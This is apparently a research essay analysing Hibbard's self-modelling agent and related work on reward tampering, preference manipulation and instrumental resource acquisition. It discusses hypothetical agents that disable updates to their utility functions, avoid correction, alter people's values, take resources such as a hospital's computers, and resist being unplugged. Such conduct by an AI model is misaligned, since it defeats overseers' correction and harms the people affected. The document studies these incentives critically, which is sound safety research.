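Hibbard argues that learning the updating procedure removes the conflict, because the agent learns its updates along with everything else that determines its values. In a February 2015 letter to Benja Fallenstein, he wrote that the function the agent learns can cover every element of the agent definition, including how its environment model and utility function change as its history grows. He was more definite a month later in an interview, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). He called updates "special" actions, said that a self-modelling agent includes them in the value function it learns, and concluded that "there is no inconsistency."

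Suppose people come to like public gardens more over time. The agent builds a garden at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the people of those times rate life with the garden at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 per step. If γ is 0.9, the observed values settle at 3, 4 and 5. A program that adds 1 every hundred steps fits this record well, unlike one with a constant rating, and predicts 6 for a garden built at step 400. The agent has then learned something about how its utility function changes, and Hibbard argues that no separate rule is left to conflict with what it has learned.

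Whether this also removes the motive to block an update depends on whose ratings go into each observed value.

### A utility function of three histories

Hibbard's utility function u(hₘ, hₓ, h) depends on three histories:

- The agent learns its environment model from hₘ.
- The people who give the ratings are those who exist at the end of hₓ, with the values they hold then.
- They rate the events of h.

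To compute u(h₁₀₀, h₁₂₀, h₁₅₀), the agent learns a model from the first 100 steps, uses it to simulate the people of step 120, and asks them to rate the world of step 150. It runs the model twice and connects the two runs so the simulated people can explore the later world through pictures and sound before they rate it. They may misjudge that world because they have not lived in it. Hibbard expects that most would still give low ratings to a catastrophe they could see.

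To score a past action, the agent has to decide which model and which people to use. Hibbard writes the score as a past value, with both choices left open:

pvₜ(i, l, k) = discrete( Σⱼ γ^(j−i) u(hₗ, hₖ, hⱼ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)) ), with j running from i to t

Here i is the step of the action, l is the step the model comes from, and k is the step the people come from. The rest is the same as in the earlier formula for observed values.

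### Fixed or moving evaluators

One option is to use the same people to evaluate the agent's whole record of past actions. The agent keeps the model from step m, when it first had a good enough model to act on, and takes its evaluators from a step k(t) that moves forward with time. At step 200 it might score all its past actions using the people of step 190, and at step 201 using the people of step 191. At any step the record contains only one group's ratings, so the learned program treats values as constant, but the agent's definition replaces that group at the next step. Hibbard concludes that the agent might remove the rule that moves k(t) forward, which is the conflict he set out to avoid.

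The other option is to set both l and k to i − 1, so that the model and the people come from just before each action. The people of step 99 rate everything after the action at step 100, and those of step 199 rate everything after the action at step 200. The record then shows how values have changed, as it does for the gardens. Hibbard chooses this option, but he thinks it gives the agent an incentive to change people so they give higher ratings.

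That incentive doesn't follow from the formula. As Hibbard himself notes in the workshop paper, the ratings for an action come from people as they were before it. Suppose people rate ordinary help at 0.5 per step, and the agent could spend one step on brain surgery that would make them rate everything afterwards at 0.9. Before the surgery, they would rate the operation at 0 and life after it at 0.3 per step. If γ is 0.9, the settled values are as follows:

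- Ordinary help is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.
- Surgery is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 2.7.
- Each action after the surgery is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

An agent that predicts these values correctly compares 2.7 with 5 and leaves people alone. The surgery makes the later 9s possible, but they count only towards the value of later actions.

The incentive would exist if people rated each moment by the values they held at that moment. Surgery would then be worth 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the agent would operate. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this scoring real-time reward in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one +100. The system's total reward from showing them is therefore positive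 from the third step on.

Hibbard's first option can also reward changing people, because the evaluators may come from after the action. Suppose the agent gets people addicted to a game at step 50. Before the addiction, they would have rated a life of playing it at 0.2 per step, but now they rate it at 0.9. At step 200, the people of step 190 score the action of step 50, and the record gives it a value of about 9. Hibbard says that with a single group of evaluators the model can't learn any correlation between actions and changes in values. This is right for a change that raises all ratings equally, but wrong for one that makes people like the results of that change.

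### The motive to prevent change

Using ratings from before the action stops the agent from gaining by corrupting its evaluators, but gives it a reason to resist updates. John Smith's agent had a current utility function that rated allowing the update at 6.3 and disabling it at 8.1. Under Hibbard's formula, the function in place before the choice scores everything that follows, so the agent would record these same numbers as its observed values. If it has learned to predict them accurately, it disables the update.

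Learning the updating procedure doesn't remove the conflict. The learned program can represent that next year's utility function will score next year's actions, but this year's function still scores this year's action, including all its consequences next year.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reaches the same conclusion about realistic agents, which judge the future by their current function and foresee how changing it would alter their later actions. In one example, designers want an agent to collect diamonds, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user would correct the function, so a realistic agent avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that ignores the effect of the correction on its later actions collects diamonds.

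Hibbard's agent is more like the one that avoids the user, because it learns from what happened after each action. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this difference in agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. Suppose a robot gets 10 for crossing a room, but half the time a supervisor stops it there and it gets nothing. A detour is worth 7. Q-learning values the room by the best action available in it, which is worth 10, so the robot goes in. A method that learns from the actions carried out values the room at 5, the average, so the robot takes the detour. Updating the utility function is a similar intervention, because it replaces the actions the agent would have chosen under its current function.

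Hibbard could try to make his agent ignore such interventions, but Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent that ignores changes to its actions also fails to avoid damaging itself. Hibbard designed the self-modelling agent to predict the effects of damage and upgrades, and these effects come partly from changes in its later actions. To be safe, the agent would have to predict those changes but ignore the ones caused by updates to its utility function.

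The same motive applies to human values. If people today would give a low rating to the way of life their grandchildren will prefer, the agent has a reason to stop that preference from developing. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. In their example, Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, so the system steers him back to conspiracy theories whenever he starts to recover. Learning his preferences again may not help, because he will still be a conspiracy theorist and will ask for the same thing. Hibbard's agent uses new evaluators at every step, but they will have the same values as earlier evaluators if the agent has already kept people from changing.

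The agent could also have reasons to change people other than raising their ratings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. But people's values do have such effects, because people act on them. Someone who likes clean streets might give a high rating to a city where nobody wants to drop litter, and the agent could produce that city by changing what its residents want.

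### Giving value 0 to actions that raise ratings

To stop the agent from corrupting its evaluators, Hibbard adds a filter to the second option. For each past action, the agent compares the ratings of people at a later step n with the ratings of people just before the action:

δₜ(i−1, n) = pvₜ(i, i−1, n) − pvₜ(i, i−1, i−1)

Both groups rate the same events using the same environment model, so only their values differ. A positive δ means that the later people rate the results of the action more highly than the earlier people did. In the surgery example, the changed people value the operation at 8.1 if they also rate the operation itself at 0. The earlier people valued it at 2.7, so δ is 5.4.

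Hibbard offers three conditions, and the designers have to choose one:

- **Condition 1:** no difference is above 0 at any step from i to t.
- **Condition 2:** the sum of the differences is not above 0.
- **Condition 3:** the sum is not above 0 after the agent multiplies the first difference by 1, the second by 2, and so on.

If an action meets the chosen condition, the agent keeps its past value as the observed value. Otherwise the observed value is 0, the lowest possible.

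The conditions can disagree. Suppose the agent puts people through a treatment that they resent at first but that later makes them easier to please. The differences are −0.2 just after the action and +0.05 at each of the next two steps. If earlier differences stay the same as new ones arrive, the results are:

| Differences so far | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Passes | Passes (−0.20) | Passes (−0.20) |
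| −0.2, +0.05 | Fails | Passes (−0.15) | Passes (−0.10) |
| −0.2, +0.05, +0.05 | Fails | Passes (−0.10) | Fails (+0.05) |

After three steps, the treatment passes only Condition 2, because the early resentment outweighs the later rise. If the differences stay at +0.05, it also fails Condition 2 from the sixth step onward. Condition 3 gives later differences more weight, so it detects the change sooner.

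Hibbard describes Condition 3 as testing whether a line fitted to the differences slopes downwards. His formula tests this only if the line has to start at 0 just before the action. For example, differences of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 are rising, but the formula gives −1.0, so they pass.

The larger problem is that the filter responds to any rise in ratings, whatever the cause. Hibbard treats δ as a measure of how much the action itself changed people's values, but later actions and outside events can also make it positive. If the agent operates on people at step 50, they may then give higher ratings to the results of its action at step 40. Under Condition 1, that earlier action gets 0 as well, even though it was harmless.

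The gardens fail the conditions for the same reason. People at step 200 rate life with a garden at 0.4, while people at step 99 rated it at 0.3, so the garden from step 100 fails all three conditions unless ratings fell in between. Its observed value changes from 3 to 0. Hibbard wanted the agent to learn how values change, but when people come to like something more, the filter removes the evidence from the record.

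### Education and honest persuasion

The filter can block education too. Suppose the agent truthfully explains how a vaccine works, and people who had rated a future with mass vaccination at 0.5 now rate it at 0.7. The explanation gets a value of 0. The filter would pass a truthful warning that lowers people's ratings, but it would also pass a lie that frightens them into lowering their ratings. An agent could also make half the population easier to please and the other half harder by the same amount, which would leave the average rating unchanged and δ at 0.

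Hibbard expects advanced AI to educate people and reduce poverty, and thinks their values may then converge on the common good. The filter would allow this only if people didn't also come to rate the results more highly.

Because 0 is the lowest value, an agent that predicts the filter's effects has a reason to prevent ratings from rising at all. It might keep people away from evidence that would make them like its work more. Hibbard's filter therefore gives the agent an incentive to preserve people's preferences. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish this from having no incentive to change preferences. They consider having no such incentive often preferable, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

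A better test would compare people's values after an action with what they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way, with a policy of doing nothing as the baseline. A growing taste for gardens would then count against the agent only if the agent had caused it. The baseline is harder to calculate than Hibbard's difference, because the agent must simulate a world in which it did not act.

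Even with this baseline, Carroll and colleagues found no satisfactory rule. They compared eight ways to decide whose preferences count, and each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One rule requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing, and in most of the paper's examples the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing. Another allows influence if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. This could permit some therapy or teaching, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

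In Hibbard's design, accurate predictions would make much of the filter unnecessary. The agent already values ordinary help at 5 and surgery at 2.7, so lowering surgery's value to 0 doesn't change its choice. The filter changes the agent's choice only when the action ranked first by people's earlier ratings fails the condition. Suppose the change came from therapy that people wanted, and they had rated life after it at 0.7 per step. The therapy would be worth 6.3 even if its first step were worth nothing, so the agent would provide it unless the filter were in place.

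### When the learned model is inaccurate

The filter could be more useful for an agent whose predictions are only approximate. If an agent performs surgery on people, its record contains one low value followed by many high ones, and a crude model might associate the surgery with the high values.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners would pursue this kind of delayed benefit when they weren't supposed to. In one test, an agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent's move was its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its present reward but raised the next one. The agent was meant to care only about the present reward, so it should always have defected. Ordinary learning algorithms generally did defect, though Q-learning sometimes cooperated. Cooperation became much more common when the researchers used population-based training, which runs several learners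 in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This outer process could select for the delayed benefit, even though each learner's own objective left it out.

The same could happen if designers trained several copies of Hibbard's agent and kept the ones with the highest average observed values. Over ten steps, a copy that operated on people at the first step and then gave ordinary help would record one value of 2.7 and nine values of 9, for an average of about 8.4. A copy that only helped would average 5. The filter would lower the first copy's average only to 8.1, because the nine later actions would be rated by people the surgery had already changed, and so would pass. Designers who selected copies this way would therefore favour the one that had changed people, with or without the filter.

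The agent also has to learn from the filter about actions it has not yet taken. Hibbard acknowledges that this depends on how well the model generalises from past to future. He finds it hard to imagine proving that it will generalise well, though designers might be able to estimate the probability. Good examples would be hard to supply, because designers can force upgrades on an agent during training but can't acceptably have it manipulate people. If the record contains only crude manipulation, the model might not recognise a subtler kind.

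### What the no-self-modification proof leaves open

Hibbard shows that an ideal agent would preserve a closely related design. He defines a single fixed utility function in which the people of step t − 1 rate the events of step t, and the utility is 0 while any past action fails the filter's condition. By Proposition 8.1, an ideal agent with this function would not replace it. The function includes the rule for moving from one group of evaluators to the next, so the agent would keep that rule too.

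A different function scores the self-modelling agent's actions. It uses separate evaluators for each moment, as real-time reward does, so surgery would be worth 8.1 without the filter. The filter reduces this to 0. The ideal planner therefore needs the filter, but the filter also leaves it with a reason to prevent any rise in ratings.

The self-modelling agent itself breaks four assumptions of the proof, and Hibbard has a reply for each.

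The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility exactly, but a real agent has to approximate it. Hibbard suggests that designers estimate the approximation errors and start the agent only when these are small enough. The acceptable error depends on how close the alternatives are in value. With its better starting function, John Smith's agent preferred the update by only 8.55 to 8.1, so an error of 6% in either value could reverse the choice.

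The proof also assumes that the agent evaluates an action by working through its own later choices, whereas the self-modelling agent predicts a total from its record. Hibbard replies that the self-modelling agent still takes the action with the highest expected value, and that the success of DeepMind's Atari player suggests that such predictions can be accurate. But the scoring rules of an Atari game don't change during play, so the Atari results don't show how a learner would treat a change to its own utility function. More accurate predictions wouldn't solve the problem either, since John Smith's agent came to disable the update by predicting correctly.

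The third assumption is that the environment can affect the agent only through its observations. Every physical machine violates this, because something in the world could damage or reprogram it. Hibbard doubts that anyone could prove the assumption holds for a real agent, and recommends devoting significant resources to defending the agent.

Finally, the proof excludes random choices. Hibbard's agent chooses at random only when it predicts that doing so will have the highest value, so he considers the exception consistent with maximising utility. This exception is probably the least serious of the four, though the decision to choose at random relies on the same predictions as the agent's other choices.

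Hibbard accepts that he has no proof that the agent will keep to its designers' intention. He claims only that the agent's definition includes no actions inconsistent with those the model learns, and that this makes the agent less likely to modify its definition. The claim of consistency is reasonable, because the definition uses the evaluators from just before each action and no longer replaces the evaluators for the whole record at every step. The claim that the agent is less likely to modify its definition needs a further argument, because an agent can have a motive to block an update even when its definition contains no contradiction.

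Hibbard also proposes removing actions that would directly modify the agent's program from its set of actions. The agent could still modify its program indirectly, for example by building another agent to operate on it. He says such actions are too complex and subtle for a simple filter to exclude, so the design has to remove the motive for them. But his scoring rule leaves that motive in place whenever the agent foresees an update whose results would score badly enough under its current utility function.

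## Does a self-modelling agent have reason to acquire resources?

An agent might take resources from people because it predicts that doing so will bring more utility, which is also why it might block an update to its utility function. Energy, materials and computing power help with so many tasks that an agent with almost any utility function could have a reason to want more of them. Hibbard calls actions like these instrumental actions, because the agent takes them only as a means to something else.

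Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". The transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would steal resources, copy itself to other machines and try to stop people from unplugging it, because all of this would help it play more chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies similar reasoning to efficiency. A system spends resources on an improvement once and benefits from it for as long as it runs, so it gains most by improving early.

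In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) puts the argument more cautiously. Some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. But he describes exceptions, such as an agent that can rely on expert advice and so may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Similarly, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less.

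### A formal version of the argument

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into theorems. Its model divides the universe into regions. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions it can take, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if every final state of that region has the same utility.

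Suppose an agent makes machines in a factory and could cut timber in a nearby wood. Its best plan without the timber has a utility of 10, and with the timber it could reach 14. If it is indifferent to the wood, every optimal plan includes taking something from it. The theorem has three conditions:

- Cutting the timber has to be what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions that produces new resources and returns everything it borrows at each step.
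- The agent can borrow only resources that its plan for the factory leaves free.
- The timber has to make possible a better result in the factory than the agent could get without it.

If the timber were useless, the last condition would fail. Some optimal plan would still include cutting it, but others might not. The theorem also covers an agent that cares a little about the wood. If the state of the wood can change the agent's utility by at most 3, the agent still takes something, because 14 is more than 10 + 3. The theorem would no longer apply if that change could be as large as 5.

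An agent could satisfy Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem by cutting down one tree, so the theorem is weak support for their claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". Their stronger evidence is a toy world in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more than others. The agent does not leave a region as its inhabitants might want it, whether or not it gives the region any weight. If it gives no weight to a region of 50 bits, and there are at least 50 zeros elsewhere, every optimal plan burns at least 49 of the 50 bits. If it gives the region some weight, it burns the bits or sets them to 1, and leaves at most one 0.

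Critics of the general argument have replied that advanced agents would trade with people, or leave them alone because there are far more resources elsewhere. In the model, the agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by using force. It also takes nearby resources even when there are more elsewhere, unless taking them would use up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this exception applies to Earth, where sunlight alone delivers about 10⁷ joules a day to each square metre of land.

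The model leaves out the disadvantage of waiting, because utility depends only on the final state. Its definition of a cheap lunch also excludes most investments. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of one, but panels that take a year to generate the energy used to make them don't return what they use at each step. The agent also finds the best plan without effort, so it has no use for a faster computer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model doesn't suit agents with limited computing power, and suggest that such agents might have an additional reason to acquire more of it.

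### Hibbard's argument about computing power

Hibbard had already argued in his 2014 paper that limited agents have this additional reason. His argument has four premises:

1. An agent with limited computing power has to approximate its environment model and its values.
2. More computing power makes these approximations more accurate.
3. More accurate approximations bring more utility.
4. The agent can learn from its record how its utility depends on its computing power.

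The first premise is secure, since the search for the best model grows exponentially with the length of the history.

A faster computer usually helps an agent choose better actions, but it can also help the agent follow a mistaken model more closely. Suppose the agent's environment model includes a bridge that has collapsed. With a slow computer, the agent might miss the short route across the bridge and take a longer, safe one, whereas with a faster computer it finds the short route and drives into the river. The agent might avoid this by using some of the extra computing power to improve its model, but only if its observations contain evidence about the bridge.

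Hibbard's example for the third premise is the relation Ferreira found between a chess program's Elo rating and how far ahead it searches. But a rating isn't a utility. A player rated 100 points above an opponent expects to score about 0.64 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Suppose each extra level of search adds 100 points, and a program starts with the same rating as its opponent. The first extra level raises its expected score from 0.50 to 0.64, while the eighth raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. If each level takes six times as much computing as the one before, the eighth needs about 280,000 times as much as the first. So more computing power can keep improving the program's play long after it stops making much difference to its results.

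Fallenstein's hardware-upgrade example, which Hibbard quotes in a letter, supports the fourth premise. But a small model could overestimate how much the upgrades help. Suppose practice raises the agent's utility by 0.05 every hundred steps, whatever hardware it has. If the agent also gets an upgrade every hundred steps, it can't tell from its record whether practice or the upgrades caused the improvement. It would need some periods without upgrades, or upgrades at irregular times.

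Hibbard concludes that the agent will choose actions to increase its computing resources. The premises don't quite support this, because they don't account for what the agent would have to give up to get those resources.

### When an upgrade is worth its cost

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 0.5 per step. It could spend three steps upgrading, with a utility of 0 in each, and then get 0.7 per step. Carrying on as before is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), and upgrading is worth γ³ × 0.7/(1 − γ).

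| γ | Carrying on | Upgrading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 1.79 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 0.99 | 50.00 | 67.92 |

The agent gains from the upgrade if γ³ is above 5/7, or γ is above about 0.894. Bostrom also notes that an agent that discounts the future steeply may have no reason to invest. Hibbard recommends a γ close to 1, which therefore gives agents more reason to expand.

When γ is 0.9, upgrading is only slightly better than carrying on without the upgrade. If the upgrade took four steps instead of three, it would be worth 4.59, and if it raised utility to 0.68 instead of 0.7, it would be worth 4.96. In either case, the agent would do better to carry on without it. The agent also has to keep running long enough to benefit, and it gains from upgrading only if it has at least 29 steps left, including the three for the upgrade.

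Hibbard's agent has to wait equally long for its record to show the benefit. The observed value of the upgrade is 0 for the first three steps and doesn't pass 5 until it includes 29 utilities. If the agent had to decide about a second upgrade before then, its record would wrongly suggest that the first was a mistake.

Discounting doesn't necessarily stop expansion once it has begun. Bostrom points out that an agent discounts what it will later give up to expand as well as what it will later gain. If an upgrade is worthwhile now, the same upgrade on the same terms will be worthwhile a thousand steps later. The agent stops when further upgrades would bring too little for what it gives up.

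### Whether the self-model creates the incentive

Self-modelling might create the incentive to acquire resources, reveal an incentive that already existed, or let the agent act on it. To separate these possibilities, suppose four agents with γ = 0.9 are offered the same upgrade. Each gets 0.5 per step now and would get 0.7 after upgrading.

| Agent | Predicted value of upgrading | Choice |
|---|---|---|
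| Forward planner that assumes its abilities stay the same | 3.65 | Carries on |
| Self-modelling agent with an accurate record of upgrades | 5.10 | Upgrades |
| Self-modelling agent that has never had an upgrade | Depends on how its model extrapolates | Could do either |
| Agent with a built-in rule to expand | None | Upgrades |

The forward planner's equations leave out the benefit of calculating better, so it expects to give up three steps of utility and then go on getting 0.5 per step, which gives a figure of 0.729 × 5.

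All four agents would gain from the upgrade, so the self-model doesn't create the incentive. Before introducing the self-model, Hibbard argues in the 2014 paper that a limited agent will seek more computing power. The agent that cuts timber also has a reason to take resources, though it has no self-model.

A self-model can slightly increase the incentive to acquire resources. Learning one takes computing power, so a self-modelling agent has more use for a fast computer. An inaccurate self-model could also lead the agent to expand by mistake, as with the earlier rule that predicted a benefit from upgrading even for an agent that already had the maximum value.

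The claim that a self-model reveals the incentive has better support, at least for computing power. The second agent chooses correctly because its record includes results that the planner's equations leave out. Hibbard argues in his book that an agent will choose to increase its computing resources if it models the consequences of its own limits. Bostrom makes a similar distinction when he says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons they have. A self-model is less important for timber or energy. A forward planner can work out what it would do with more timber, because timber makes new actions possible in the environment it already models.

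A planner could also learn the benefit of a faster computer without self-modelling, if its designers measured how performance varies with speed and gave it the result. If they told it to expect 0.7 per step after the upgrade, it would calculate 5.10 too.

Once the agent has an accurate prediction, it can act on the incentive if upgrading is one of its available actions. But the agent with the built-in rule acts without predicting anything, so acting on the incentive doesn't require a self-model either.

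Omohundro puts the two steps in the opposite order, with the desire to improve leading to the self-model. He expects a system that could improve itself to want a detailed self-model first, because a careless change could damage its goals. Such a system must already be able to foresee some of the effects of self-improvement. Hibbard's forward planner can't, so it would have no reason to build a self-model unless its designers gave it one.

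### When the agent has little reason to expand

An agent that has never been upgraded might gain from an upgrade but be unable to predict the gain. The simplest program that fits its record might treat upgrading like any other action and predict a value of 5, or associate it with past interruptions and predict less. The agent might then never try an upgrade, just as the left-or-right agent never discovered that it had stopped making mistakes.

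An agent that already gets the maximum utility of 1 at every step can't gain anything. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, carrying on is worth 10, while an upgrade that forfeits one step's utility is worth 9. But an agent may be unsure that it has reached the maximum. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. It would keep checking as long as nothing else had a higher expected utility.

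Hibbard's model-based utility function can lead to the same behaviour, because it averages over the possible states of the world. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that it has failed, so its expected utility is 0.98 per step, or 9.8 over ten steps. Better sensors would let it correct any failure and get 1 per step. If installing them reduced its utility to 0.9 for one step, its total would be 0.9 + 9 = 9.9, so it would install them. If installing them reduced its utility to 0 for that step, its total would be only 9, so it would not.

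The agent also has no reason to expand if its evaluators would dislike the result enough. Suppose the upgrade would take electricity that people need, and they would rate life afterwards at 0.3 on average instead of 0.7. Upgrading would then be worth 0.729 × 3 = 2.19, and the agent would carry on without upgrading. Hibbard wants people's ratings to determine which instrumental actions are worthwhile. He doesn't want to prevent them all, since they include scientific discovery and invention, and people often like the results.

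The average can be high even when some people lose badly. If 90 people out of 100 would rate life after the upgrade at 0.8 and the other ten at 0, the average is 0.72. Upgrading is then worth 5.25, so the agent upgrades, although this ruins ten lives. Hibbard adjusts the average to protect minorities, but leaves the designers to choose how strong the protection is. The protection also depends on the agent predicting the consequences correctly and modelling people's values accurately. Hibbard assumes that an AI system more capable than people would do both well enough to avoid futures that a significant majority would dislike.

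The timber theorem has a similar limit. An agent's concern for a region protects it only if the agent values the region more than what it stands to gain elsewhere. If the utility function is human ratings, the ratings of people who benefit can likewise outweigh those of people who don't.

### Matching pennies and the arms race for computing power

When agents compete, the benefit of an upgrade depends on what the other agents have, as well as on the agent and its task. Hibbard studied this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails at the same time. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. A player who can predict the opponent's choice always wins.

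In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard divides deterministic players, those that make no random choices, into classes according to how much computing they use. He builds on a result by Shane Legg to show that, for any given class, some player can learn to predict every player in it. But for every class of predictors, some player can learn to evade them all. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side has enough computing power to simulate the other.

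He then ran simulations in which each player recorded past games in a table and used it to predict the next choice. The length of a player's table represented its computing resources. The tables started at equal length, and a player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. He also varied how fast the total length of the two tables grew, to represent games in which one player's gain needn't be the other's loss. Over a wide range of settings, one player ended up with all the resources and the other never recovered. Hibbard called the game an "unstable computational resources arms race" and argued that more intelligent machines would increase economic and political inequality.

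The rules of the simulations awarded table space to the winner, so the players didn't choose to acquire resources. The results don't show whether an agent would seek resources, but they suggest why it might benefit from doing so early. A small advantage leads to more wins, which lead to a larger advantage. An economy could behave differently if the weaker side could trade, find allies or leave the competition, none of which is possible in matching pennies.

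Hibbard found that the game becomes stable if the players choose at random often enough. Suppose the stronger player predicts every deliberate choice the weaker one makes but has to guess the random ones, and each game moves one table entry from the loser to the winner. If the weaker player chooses at random in 20% of games, then on average it wins 10 games in 100 and loses a net 80 entries. At 80%, it wins 40 and loses a net 20 entries. If it always chooses at random, it wins half the games and has no net loss on average.

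The opponent then has no use for more computing power in this game, because nothing it calculates can improve on a guess. The random player might still benefit from more. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) points out that it is easy to avoid losing this game but harder to take every chance to win. If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, a player who wants to match wins 70% of games by always showing heads, but only 50% by choosing at random. A player with more computing power might detect a subtler pattern in the opponent's choices. The arms race stops completely only if both players are unpredictable.

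This is why Hibbard gives the self-modelling agent the option of choosing at random. If a stronger agent is predicting its choices, the self-modelling agent will record low values for each deliberate choice and a higher value for random ones. It can then learn to choose at random without knowing who is predicting it or how.

With the random option, the agent can choose one action more often than another that has the same average value. For each ordinary action, it draws one of the values it considers possible, with a chance proportional to the value times its probability. It then takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose one action is equally likely to have a value of 0.8 or 0.2, and another is equally likely to have a value of 0.6 or 0.4, so both average 0.5. The agent draws 0.8 for the first action four times in five, which beats either value of the second, so it takes the first action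 80% of the time. An opponent who knew this could predict the agent's choice correctly 80% of the time.

The formula also fails if the agent is certain to get nothing from any ordinary action, because all the weights are then 0 and can't be turned into probabilities. The designers would need another rule for that case, such as giving each action an equal chance.

The method also requires a private source of random numbers. Hibbard thinks the agent might find one even without a built-in random option, because it could learn that secret random numbers bring it more utility. The source would then be another resource the agent had reason to acquire and protect.

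### Learning from forced upgrades

Hibbard's book divides the agent's development into three stages. In the first, a system observes the world and learns an environment model but takes no actions. Separate agents that the designers consider safe talk to people and act in its place. In the second, the self-modelling agent starts to run, and the designers upgrade it, damage it, make it protect itself and make it choose actions at random, so that its record shows how each affects its values. In the third, it chooses its own actions, including upgrades.

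Forced upgrades solve the problem of an agent that has never been upgraded. If the designers upgraded the agent at irregular times and sometimes reversed an upgrade, this could also help it separate the effects of hardware from those of practice.

Hibbard insists that the agent should learn when to expand rather than follow a built-in rule requiring it to. An agent with such a rule would take the electricity that people needed, even though upgrading was worth 2.19 and carrying on was worth 5. He also worries that an agent with a built-in rule for self-protection might treat people as potential threats and disable them as a precaution. If the agent instead decides whether to expand or protect itself by predicting the value of each action, people's ratings can count against those actions. As with a built-in update, the agent would also have a reason to remove a built-in rule whenever following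 it lowered its utility.

Hibbard doesn't want to forbid expansion, since he designed the agent to improve its approximations. Omohundro argues that a capable system would treat a barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build another agent to do the work. Hibbard similarly recommends that the program allow more efficient methods, so the agent can use them without breaking its own rules.

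New hardware might give wrong answers, so Hibbard includes functions that test whether it is reliable enough. The agent's value model can call these functions but doesn't have to. Suppose the agent has received low values from rented computers that failed the test and high values from those that passed. A short program that includes the test will fit this record well, so the agent will avoid computers that fail it. Hibbard leaves the test optional because a compulsory test could conflict with the actions the agent predicts will bring the most utility.

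Training could wrongly teach the agent that acquiring hardware harms no one. If the designers supply all the hardware in the second stage, every upgrade in the agent's record will be one that took nothing from anyone. In the third stage, the agent might get its next upgrade by taking over a hospital's computers. A forward planner with Hibbard's utility function would predict the consequences and ask its simulated people to rate them. The self-modelling agent relies on its value model instead. Unless that model has learned from other events how people rate such harm, it may predict the same benefit as from earlier upgrades. The low ratings would enter the record only after the agent had taken the computers, and the designers can't acceptably make it commit such thefts as training.

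## Does self-prediction, or not knowing one's goals, favour power?

An agent with all the computing power it can use could still have reasons to want more control over its surroundings. Hayashi and Takahashi argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that Self-AIXI, the idealised agent that predicts its own actions, seeks power as a direct result of its objective. Another argument is that an agent that doesn't yet know what it values, but expects to find out, has a reason to keep many outcomes within reach until then.

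### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Suppose an agent stands in a hall with eight doors, each leading to a different room, and chooses a door at random. Anyone who sees which room it is in can tell which door it took, and so learns log₂ 8 = 3 bits about its choice. Its empowerment in the hall is 3 bits. If all eight doors led to the same room, the observer would learn nothing, and the agent's empowerment would be 0. It would also be 0 if the agent ended up in a random room whichever door it took.

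For a sequence of actions z and the situation s that follows it, the definition is:

empowerment = max_p E[ log₂( p(z | s) / p(z) ) ]

Here p(z) is the probability that the agent chooses z, p(z | s) is the probability that it chose z given that s followed, and E is the average over what might happen. The maximum is over all possible distributions p(z), so an agent that always takes the fifth door still has an empowerment of 3 bits, because it could use the other doors.

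Since p(z | s) is usually hard to calculate, researchers replace it with an approximation q(z | s). The result is called variational empowerment. Before taking any maximum, it splits into two parts:

E[ log₂( q(z | s) / p(z) ) ] = E[ log₂( p(z | s) / p(z) ) ] − E[ log₂( p(z | s) / q(z | s) ) ]

The last term is the loss from errors in q, and it is never negative. In the hall, if q gives the correct door a probability of 1/2, variational empowerment is log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/8) = 2 bits, one bit less than the true empowerment.

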